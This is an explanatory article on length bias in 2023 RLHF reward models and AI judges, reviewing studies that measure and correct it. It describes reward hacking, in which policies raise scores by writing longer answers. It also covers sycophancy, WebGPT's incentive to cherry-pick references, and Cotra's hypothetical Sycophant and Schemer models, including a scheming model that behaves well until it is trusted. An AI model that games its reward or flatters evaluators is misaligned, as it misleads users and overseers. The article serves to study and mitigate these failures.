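# Length bias in 2023 reward models and AI judges, and what it showed about training AI to please its evaluators

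## How chatbots were trained on ratings, and the worry that they would learn to please the rater

Length bias is an evaluator's tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. The evaluator can be a person or a language model comparing two chatbot answers, or a separate model that scores answers while the chatbot is in training. Developers train chatbots to score well with such evaluators, so the chatbots tend to produce whatever the evaluators favour. Several research groups measured the bias in 2023. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured benefit of training on feedback.

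That result contributed to an argument that was already a few years old. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expected that training models on human approval would teach them to get approval, which is a different skill from being right. Whether long answers are an example of this depends largely on how the training works.

### From ratings to a trained chatbot

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further to imitate example answers that people have written, which produces the supervised model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that imitation training does not distinguish between a made-up fact and an unlucky choice of synonym. People notice the difference at once, even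 if they could not write down a rule for it, and RLHF uses their judgments to train the model.

The first step is to collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a rater preferred. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later reused. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

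Some projects gave their raters much more guidance than others. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model that searched the web and cited its sources, and they gave raters a procedure that took about ten minutes per comparison. Raters marked how well the references supported each claim, rated the sources, compared the two answers on several points, and then gave an overall verdict. Yet the team trained the reward model on the overall verdict alone and merged "much better" with "better", so the labels recorded which answer won but not why. The labels were also noisy, since two raters agreed only about 73% of the time in both the WebGPT and the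 InstructGPT projects.

Next, developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into probabilities of winning. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The reward model is fitted by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scored the preferred answer one point above the other, the loss is 0.31; if it scored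 it one point below, the loss is 1.31. Any property of an answer that helps to predict the rater's choice will reduce the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

The last step trains the chatbot itself, which researchers in this context call the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In 2023 the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). A policy that chased the score and nothing else could drift into text unlike anything the raters had compared, where the reward model's numbers mean little. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of:

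R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes the answer, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy becomes 100 times as likely as the supervised model to write a certain answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6. With β at 0.04, the standard setting that Singhal and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.18, much less than a one-point gain in score. Stiennon and colleagues also meant the penalty to keep the policy trying varied answers rather than settling on one kind.

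Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and involves no reinforcement learning. Developers draw N answers from a model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The best WebGPT model used this method with N at 64. Raters preferred its answers to the plain supervised model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the version that Nakano and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning.

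This kind of training relies on a reward model that only approximates the raters' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues tested the approximation by training a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties, which allowed more optimisation against the reward model, and having raters judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples the two models' scores began to diverge, with the model used for training giving the higher scores. Bai and colleagues described such failures as reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

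### The worry about approval

Even a perfect copy of the raters' preferences would be flawed, because raters make mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built an argument on this in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She compared AI developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging candidates only by how they behave in interviews and work trials. Three kinds of candidate can pass these tests. Some sincerely want to help. Others, whom she called Sycophants, will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The third kind, Schemers, have plans of their own and behave well until they have the job.

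Cotra uses "Sycophant" for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Such a model can do harm when people approve of something bad because it looks good on the surface. In one of her examples, a financial adviser model earns approval when its clients make a lot of money, and learns to put them into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent for a while. People might later discover this and rate the behaviour poorly, but Cotra doubted that this would solve the problem. The model might become honest or might just get better at hiding what it does, and a developer could have no way to tell which had happened.

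She also reported how optimists reply. They think rewarding a model for honest answers where people can check them is reasonably likely to make it answer honestly where people can't, because plain honesty may be the easiest behaviour for training to find. They also expect milder versions of the problem to appear early, in weaker systems, where researchers can practise on them. Length bias looks like a natural candidate for one of these milder versions.

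Cotra had in mind very powerful future models with goals of their own. Researchers applied a more modest version of the worry to chatbots. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that training on human preferences can produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are flawed or incorrect. This can happen if raters sometimes reward the wrong thing and training reinforces what they reward, even if the model has no hidden motive. Nakano and colleagues had already noticed this kind of risk in their own project. Their procedure gave WebGPT an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even when those references did not fairly reflect the evidence.

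The evidence people cited most often in 2022 and 2023 was sycophancy, which Sharma and colleagues, following Cotra, define as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In practice the word mostly meant agreeing with the user. Sycophancy made good evidence because it can be tested cleanly. A researcher asks a factual question, asks it again with a line added about what the user believes, and compares the answers. The facts are the same in both prompts, so better quality cannot explain a shift towards the user's opinion. The early tests were rather artificial, with users who announced their views outright. It was only in late 2023 that Sharma and colleagues reported the behaviour on more realistic tasks, in five commercial and open assistants.

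A preference for longer answers can't be tested as cleanly, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs, and a rater may be right to prefer it.

### Early signs that answers were getting longer

Stiennon and colleagues made the first careful measurements of length's effect in their 2020 summarisation project. To limit the effect of length on quality, they kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words in which language models count text). Even within this narrow range, the trained policies learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, raters' preference for the policies' summaries over the human-written ones dropped by about 5%, though raters still preferred those of the larger policy roughly 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the policy's advantage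 over the supervised model of the same size. Most of the gain therefore remained after controlling for length, but this task capped length tightly, and chatbots had far more room to write longer answers.

The same project found a bias in the reward model itself. The researchers had raters make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, nearly matching a separate group of raters, who chose the improved version 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model's figure fell to 62.6%, a much larger drop than the raters' fall to 76.4%. The raters seem to have had a slight preference for longer summaries, which the reward model somehow exaggerated.

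In OpenAI's next summarisation project, on whole books, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) regarded length as a significant confounder in the earlier results, so they told raters to judge each summary in relation to its own length (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). WebGPT's raters, by contrast, were told to credit additional helpful information even if it did not directly answer the question. They were to rank this above coherence, and usually to consider irrelevant information last. Singhal and colleagues list WebGPT among the projects that noted longer outputs after RLHF.

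InstructGPT also tended to give long, hedging answers to simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it, then discussed the ball's size, weight and density before saying that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instruction to raters to reward humility about what one knows. The raters may therefore have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it acknowledged that the model was "often excessively verbose". It attributed this to over-optimisation and to the people who ranked the answers, who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

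By 2023 it was clear that optimising language models for ratings tended to make their answers longer. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed that used language models to imitate human raters, answers averaged 278 characters from the supervised model, 570 with best-of-16 sampling and 637 after PPO (the paper gives this last figure in tokens, apparently a slip). The researchers asked whether the higher win rates came from better facts and reasoning or from style. The increase was smaller in summarisation, where *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports averages of 132 characters for the supervised model, 161 after training on human feedback and 164 after training on AI feedback. Both trained models kept their lead over the supervised model when the researchers adjusted for length.

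Singhal and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that earlier work had noticed the lengthening but "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". On that view the optimiser was at fault, and the reward model and its raters could be sound. Their description of earlier work seems mostly fair, though a little harsh on the people who had measured the reward model's bias in 2020 or blamed the raters in 2022. But PPO could not fully explain the lengthening. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-16 sampling had already doubled the length without PPO, using only a reward model to choose among sixteen answers.

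The idea was plausible, however, because some algorithms do lengthen answers regardless of what raters prefer. *RL in Name Only* (2025) trained a small model with GRPO, a later relative of PPO, and sorted its answers into correct and incorrect. The correct ones stayed about the same length while the incorrect ones grew. The paper traced this to how GRPO spreads credit and blame evenly over an answer's tokens and scales them by its length, so that a wrong answer is penalized less per token the longer it runs.

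Later work on length bias in reward models has not settled what an unbiased reward model would look like. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it.

This raised two questions. The first is where a preference for length entered the process that led from raters' labels to the finished chatbot, and at which stage it grew. The second is whether a chatbot that writes at length because length scores well is an example of the evaluator-pleasing Cotra had warned about, or whether it was often just giving people the fuller answers they wanted.

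## How a slight preference for longer answers became a strong one in the reward model

To find where the preference for length came from, Singhal and colleagues examined the training process in parts, starting with the labels. They used three public sets of preference data, labeled in very different ways. WebGPT's labels come from raters. The Stack data comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and its labels favor the answer to a technical question that got more upvotes. For RLCD, a dataset of conversations, a language model wrote one answer to a prompt that asked for a good response and another to a prompt that asked for an unhelpful one. The label records which prompt each answer came from, and nobody judged the answers themselves.

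All three datasets lean slightly towards longer answers. Always picking the longer of two answers would match the WebGPT label 55.7% of the time, the Stack label 59.6% and the RLCD label 63.1%, compared with 50% for picking at random. WebGPT's raters were told to credit additional information, but the lean also appears in the Stack labels, which come from votes on a website, and in the RLCD labels, which are assigned without anyone reading the answers.

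Singhal and colleagues then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting each time from the open language model Llama-7B. On pairs held back from training, the reward models picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time for WebGPT, 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD. The WebGPT result is only about six percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer. It is low even allowing for noisy labels, which limit how well any model can do on this data.

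The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Averaged over prompts, the correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in score that length accounts for, which is roughly half among WebGPT answers to the same prompt. Because each correlation compares answers to a single prompt, it can't come from some questions needing longer answers than others.

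WebGPT's labels favor longer answers the least, yet its reward model's scores correlate with length the most. The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain this. A reward model that could detect only an answer's length would reach its lowest loss on the WebGPT data by scoring the longer answer about 0.23 points higher on average, because a gap of 0.23 corresponds to a 55.7% chance of winning. That gap accurately reflects the slight preference in the labels, but the scores would correlate almost perfectly with length because nothing else would affect them. The correlation depends on how much of the score follows length compared with everything else, so it rises when a reward model has learned little else. A policy trained on such scores can raise them most dependably by writing more, even if each extra sentence adds very little to the score.

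### Which pairs the reward models learned

Singhal and colleagues looked for signs of this by tracking individual pairs through training. They ran five passes over each dataset and recorded a "confidence" for every pair, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. They ignored the first pass as too noisy and averaged the rest. A clearly positive average means the model ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin, a clearly negative one means it ranked the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and one near zero means it scored the two answers almost equally.

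Most pairs stayed near zero throughout. The researchers then sorted the pairs into bins by average confidence and counted how often the preferred answer in each bin was the longer one. This share rose almost in proportion to confidence. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs a reward model got confidently right, and usually the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong, where it had scored the longer answer higher. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT.

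The reward models' mistakes seem more informative than their successes. When these models were confidently wrong, it was mostly because of length. A model that relied on many different features of an answer would presumably be confidently wrong for many different reasons.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models learn little that is clear from most preference pairs, and that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, shape the scores. On this account, a strong length bias is a symptom of preference data that is hard to learn from. Reward models built on a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, were only slightly more accurate.

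There is good evidence that most pairs teach the model little. It is harder to establish that the easy pairs caused the reward models to rely on length. The bins show only that the models relied on it, and testing the cause requires changing the data and training again.

### Repairs to the preference data

The researchers tried three such changes. The most direct test of the account is truncation by confidence, which uses a first reward model's confidence figures to discard about half the pairs, including the easy ones, and trains a new reward model on the remaining low-confidence pairs. If a few easy pairs were corrupting the rest, the correlation with length should drop sharply.

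Length balancing removes the skew in the labels, so that length alone doesn't predict which answer was preferred. It groups pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens. If there are more pairs in which the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer than pairs in which it is 20 tokens shorter, it discards the surplus.

Random-pair augmentation adds about 25% more pairs to the original data. In each new pair, the method labels an answer that lost its original comparison as preferred over a winning answer to a different prompt, because a mediocre reply to the question should beat an excellent reply to another question. Losing answers are more often the shorter ones, so the added pairs may also count slightly against length, although the method does not target it.

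The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, with the correlation between score and length in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard reward model | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Truncation by confidence | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |
| Length balancing | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
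| Random-pair augmentation | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

Truncation, which removed the easy pairs, did not work as this explanation would suggest. On WebGPT the correlation with length hardly changed, and accuracy fell on all three datasets. The easy pairs may well strengthen the bias, but a reward model trained without them still learns to favor longer answers.

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model at 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance. Balancing discards some training data, but probably doesn't have to discard much when the skew is this small, so the lost pairs are unlikely to explain the whole drop. More likely, the reward model had relied mostly on length. On Stack, balancing also removed the correlation, but accuracy stayed at 61.9%, so the reward model had learned something besides length. A policy trained against it wrote shorter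 answers than the supervised model did.

On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward stayed at 0.62 even though the balanced data no longer favoured longer answers. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is harder to eliminate than the skew in the labels suggests. But the reward model may have learned to value qualities such as explanation and detail, which make answers longer. Some of the correlation would then reflect those qualities rather than bias, and the correlation alone isn't enough to separate the two.

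Augmentation worked best. It roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and cut it by about a third on the other two datasets without reducing accuracy, but correlations of around 0.4 remained. The one-point accuracy gain on WebGPT is within the noise for a test set of 1,600 pairs.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Other researchers changed the reward model instead of the preference data. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University in Shanghai trained two models together, then discarded one. The one they kept, the "main expert", is an ordinary reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The one they discarded, the "bias-only expert", has 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, because earlier research suggested that small models with high learning rates pick up simple, coarse patterns. They also added random noise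 to the small model's numerical representation of each token, which garbles the text's meaning but preserves its length.

Training multiplies the two experts' outputs and fits the product to the raters' labels, a technique known as a product of experts. If the small expert already accounts for the labels that length can predict, the main expert can reduce the loss much further only by learning something else. When policy training begins, the developers discard the small expert and use only the main expert's scores.

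The method produced modest gains when Shen and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models built on three language models. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 with BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 with LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 with Alpaca. In the BLOOMZ experiments, accuracy rose slightly, from 66.9% to 67.5%. Raters also preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of a policy trained in the ordinary way, by 57.5% to 42.5% with ties split evenly, although the researchers note that the sample was small.

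The gains may have been modest partly because the training didn't specify length as the pattern the small, bias-only expert should learn. The expert was supposed to pick up length on its own because it was the easiest pattern available. But in the BLOOMZ experiments it matched the raters' labels 66.6% of the time, only about a percentage point less than the main expert. An expert that had learned only length would probably do much worse, so this one seems to have learned much of what the main expert did.

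Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, told the model explicitly. Their reward model has a single body, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numerical features, and two "heads", each of which computes a score from those features as a weighted sum. One head is for quality and the other for length. During training the two scores are simply added, and the sum has to predict the raters' choices in the usual way. An extra term in the loss then pushes the heads apart:

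|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Here ρ is the correlation over each batch of training examples. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score is perfectly correlated with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with length. Another term pushes the two heads to put their weights on different features. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

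The method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. *ODIN* reports results on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, where raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with length, compared with −0.03 for the quality head, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token during policy training. This helped, but less than the two heads did. They attribute this to the penalty's ability to remove only a straight-line relationship between reward and length.

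The ordinary reward model was right 86.8% of the time when raters preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that it chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs, while the raters chose it in 66%. Some of this exaggeration is to be expected from any model that has to pick a winner. If raters prefer the longer answer in two thirds of pairs and the model can't tell which pairs are the exceptions, its best guess is the longer answer every time.

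With ODIN the corresponding accuracies were 82.4% and 45.4%. The quality head was still wrong more often than right when raters had preferred the shorter answer, and it chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, more often than the raters did. Its scores nonetheless have no correlation with length, probably because the correlation pools answers to many different prompts. Some prompts call for a line and others for a page, so a reward model can show no relationship with length across all the answers while still favouring the longer of two answers to the same question. The comparison between answers to the same question is the one that matters when a policy is learning which of its answers to repeat.

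### Shared errors in groups of reward models

Someone has to identify length as the problem before any of these repairs can be used. A more general remedy would be to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, a policy that exploits an error in one will gain little from the others.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three sizes, they trained five base models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which affects a model's starting values and the text it sees. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each base model, again with different seeds. They built ensembles of five from the resulting 25 reward models per task and size.

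On ordinary test data, the accuracies of the 25 models differed by less than a point in most cases. But when two reward models with different base models each picked the best of sixteen candidate answers, their choices differed more than half the time. Combining models in an ensemble averaged out individual errors of this kind. In one summarisation test, best-of-N sampling beat the supervised model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a base model, and 90% with an ensemble of five different base models.

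In the summarisation data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble of reward models, the policy's summaries had doubled in length and were much longer than was typical of either group. All the models in the ensemble scored long summaries highly, so averaging their scores did not correct the bias. The summaries also copied twice as much text from the original post.

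Eisenstein and colleagues found an even larger change in a dialogue task. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, with about the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. The increase apparently did not require a skew in the labels, or at least not one that shows up in a simple count.

Their explanation starts with the drift that the KL penalty is meant to limit. Once the policy's answers fall outside the range of the preference data, the reward models have to extrapolate, and models trained on the same comparisons tend to extrapolate in the same direction. If raters slightly preferred the longer of two short summaries, all the models may keep raising the score as summaries grow past any length the raters compared. Because the models agree, comparing their scores doesn't reveal the error. *Theoretical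 Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later formalized the argument. As reward models are added to an ensemble, its result approaches that of a policy trained on their average reward. That average is close to the true reward if the models have only independent errors, but it retains any bias they share.

The same mechanism can also favour shorter answers. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisers with a reward for factual consistency with the source, the policies moved towards shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances of error. Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to labels for harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. They point out that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often the harmless one. The reward models seem to learn whatever simple feature correlates with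 approval in their data, and when raters judge helpfulness, that feature tends to be length.

### Reward models in 2026

By 2026 developers had known about length bias for several years, and many had built their preference data to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models to see how well this had worked. One was an OpenAssistant model from 2023, based on a small language model, DeBERTa. The other four were recent and scored near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

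The test used grade-school mathematics, where a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. For each problem, the researchers took a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words on average). They then had a language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version.

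| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | Picks the correct answer when it is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The old model behaved much as the 2023 findings would suggest. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but appeared to do well when the correct one was longer. All four recent models have the opposite bias. AllenAI's model had the strongest bias and did little better than chance when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The developers had curated it to remove the preference for verbosity and seem to have overcorrected.

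A reward model can reasonably mark down a padded solution, since most readers would prefer 171 words of arithmetic to 477. Fein and colleagues allow reward models to consider length, as long as it doesn't cause a wrong answer to beat a right one. The recent models fail that standard too.

The recent models also don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, which has much more varied prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still had a correlation of 0.27 with length, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect questions that need longer answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was weak. On 512 general prompts with 64 candidate answers each, its absolute value averaged 0.10 across the five models. That is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, but the prompts and answers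 were different, so the comparison is loose.

Fein and colleagues also found that length bias is fairly easy to remove from a finished reward model. They recorded the model's internal activations for verbose and for concise correct solutions, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents verbosity. They then removed the part of each activation that lies along this direction before the model computed its score. This raised the accuracy of AllenAI's model on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% without lowering its accuracy on concise ones. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that its earlier accuracy came from favoring length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The researchers expect the method to work less well on more complex biases, where removing one feature can shift the bias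 to another.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) also found that the direction of the bias varied between models. In its very small probe of three pairs, an earlier Skywork model scored longer answers lower, while another open reward model, ArmoRM, was close to neutral. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) still describes favouring longer answers as a common fault of reward models. Its remedy is to generate preference data in which some pairs of answers have similar content but different lengths, and others have different content but similar lengths, so that a reward model can learn from examples in which length and content vary separately.

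Tests like the one on arithmetic need an answer key. Advice, explanations and essays usually don't have one, which, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge, makes it much harder to measure whether a reward model favors length over correctness.

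## How much of the improvement from RLHF was length

A reward model's preference for length starts to matter when developers train a policy against that model. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO against each of the ordinary reward models they had fitted to the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD data. They published the results in October 2023 and a revised version in July 2024, after the Conference on Language Modeling had accepted the paper. Most of the numbers are the same in both versions, but the revision leaves out one informative comparison, and its conclusions are bolder.

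Each policy started as a small supervised model built on Llama-7B and usually trained for only 150 to 200 steps, on 64 answers at a time, with β set to 0.04. Training for up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement. To measure quality, the researchers had the policies answer 500 prompts from outside the training data. AlpacaFarm's panel of 12 simulated raters, all built on OpenAI language models, then compared the answers in pairs. No person compared them, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so these win rates are weaker evidence than careful human raters would provide.

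PPO raised the average answer length on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The increase on Stack would probably have been larger without a limit of 256 tokens per answer, which nearly every answer there must have reached. The judges preferred the PPO policy's answer to the supervised model's 58% of the time on both WebGPT and Stack, and 63% of the time on RLCD.

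One published example shows what the extra text could look like. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the supervised model replied in one sentence that they have developed the muscle memory to keep still. After PPO, the model's reply was seven sentences long. It added that rolling over might be uncomfortable, that some people choose to stay in one position, and that medication can help with restless sleep. It concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

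### How much of the reward came from longer answers

The reward model's scores rose during PPO. The policy might have written better answers of a given length, or written long answers more often. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the average score in each bin before and after PPO. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the "non-length reward gain", the part of the rise that remains when length stays the same.

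Suppose a supervised model writes 80 short answers and 20 long ones, and the reward model scores each short answer 0 and each long one 1, for an average of 0.2. After PPO, the policy writes 20 short answers and 80 long ones, and each scores 0.1 more than answers of the same length did before. The short answers now score 0.1 and the long ones 1.1, for an average of 0.9. The average reward has risen by 0.7, but only 0.1 of that, or 14%, is non-length reward gain. The other 86% comes from writing long answers more often.

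The results for the real policies were as follows.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise at the same length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Both versions of the paper give these shares, although the first version calls the measure "weighted reward gain". On WebGPT, the policy raised its score almost entirely by writing longer answers. This fits the weakness of the WebGPT reward model, which did only slightly better than always picking the longer answer.

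On Stack, a much larger share of the improvement seems to have come from something other than length, and Singhal and colleagues offer two reasons. Technical questions may require the policy to learn more than how to write longer answers. The Stack policy was also close to its length limit, so it had little room to raise its score by writing more. With a higher limit, the non-length share might well have been smaller.

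These percentages describe the reward model's score, not the quality of the answers. If an answer grows by 40 tokens because it now includes a second relevant fact, the method attributes any resulting gain in score to length. The method also needs answers of similar length from before and after training, and there may have been few of these on WebGPT, where the averages were 100 and 230 tokens. The 2% is therefore good evidence that the policy raised its score by writing longer answers, but it doesn't mean that the other 98% of the gain was worthless to a reader.

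### A reward for length alone

The next experiment removed the reward model altogether. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward that depends only on how close an answer comes to a target length N:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / N − 1 |

The reward is highest, at 1, for an answer of exactly N tokens, and falls steadily as the answer gets longer or shorter. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64 and one of 118 scores 0.76. A string of 156 meaningless tokens would also score 1, so only the KL penalty kept the policy writing sensible text.

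The target for RLCD was 120 tokens. The first version gives the target for Stack as 200 tokens, and the revision gives it as 250. The revision is probably right, since the supervised model already averaged 203 tokens and the trained policy ended at 252.

The researchers also tried the length reward without the KL penalty. In a cruder method that involved no training, they drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. The table shows how often the judges preferred each method's answers to ordinary answers from the supervised model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

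| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about two percentage points, so the differences between the first two rows are too small to distinguish from noise. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still calls this the cleanest precedent for an apparent gain in quality that was mostly length, and notes that all the evidence for it comes from chat models trained with RLHF.

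The WebGPT results don't fit very well with the idea that the judges simply rewarded longer answers. The length-only policy's answers were only 18 tokens longer than the supervised model's, yet they won 56% of their comparisons. The longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens, longer than the length-only policy's answers, but won only 48%. On RLCD, the longest samples were also longer than the length-only policy's answers, by 19 tokens, but won 12 percentage points less often.

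The paper doesn't establish why choosing the longest sample worked so much worse. Unusually long samples from a small model probably often repeat themselves or drift away from the question, and this method selects them. The length reward discourages such samples because it falls once an answer passes the target length. The KL penalty also helps by reducing the reward for text the supervised model would be unlikely to write, so the policy loses the least reward by reaching the target with sentences that model might have written anyway. On Stack the two methods performed almost equally well, but both produced answers close to the 256-token limit, which left little room for a difference.

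The run without the KL penalty supports part of this explanation. On RLCD, removing the penalty lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%, and the average answer exceeded its 120-token target by 43 tokens. Much of the length-only policy's success on that dataset therefore seems to have depended on staying close to a supervised model that already wrote reasonable answers. But removing the penalty changed both the length and the content of the answers, so the comparison can't separate their effects. On the other two datasets, the win rate fell by three points or less, which could be noise.

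### What changed between the two versions

In the first version of Singhal and colleagues' paper, the judges compared length-only PPO directly with ordinary PPO, a comparison the revision's table omits. The length-only policy won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. WebGPT and RLCD were close to ties, but on Stack ordinary PPO was clearly better, even though both policies had beaten the supervised model by about the same margin.

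This agrees with the analysis by length, in which about half of the Stack policy's reward gain came from something other than longer responses. The revision gives only the win rates over the supervised model, so its readers could reasonably think that length explained all of the improvement on Stack as well.

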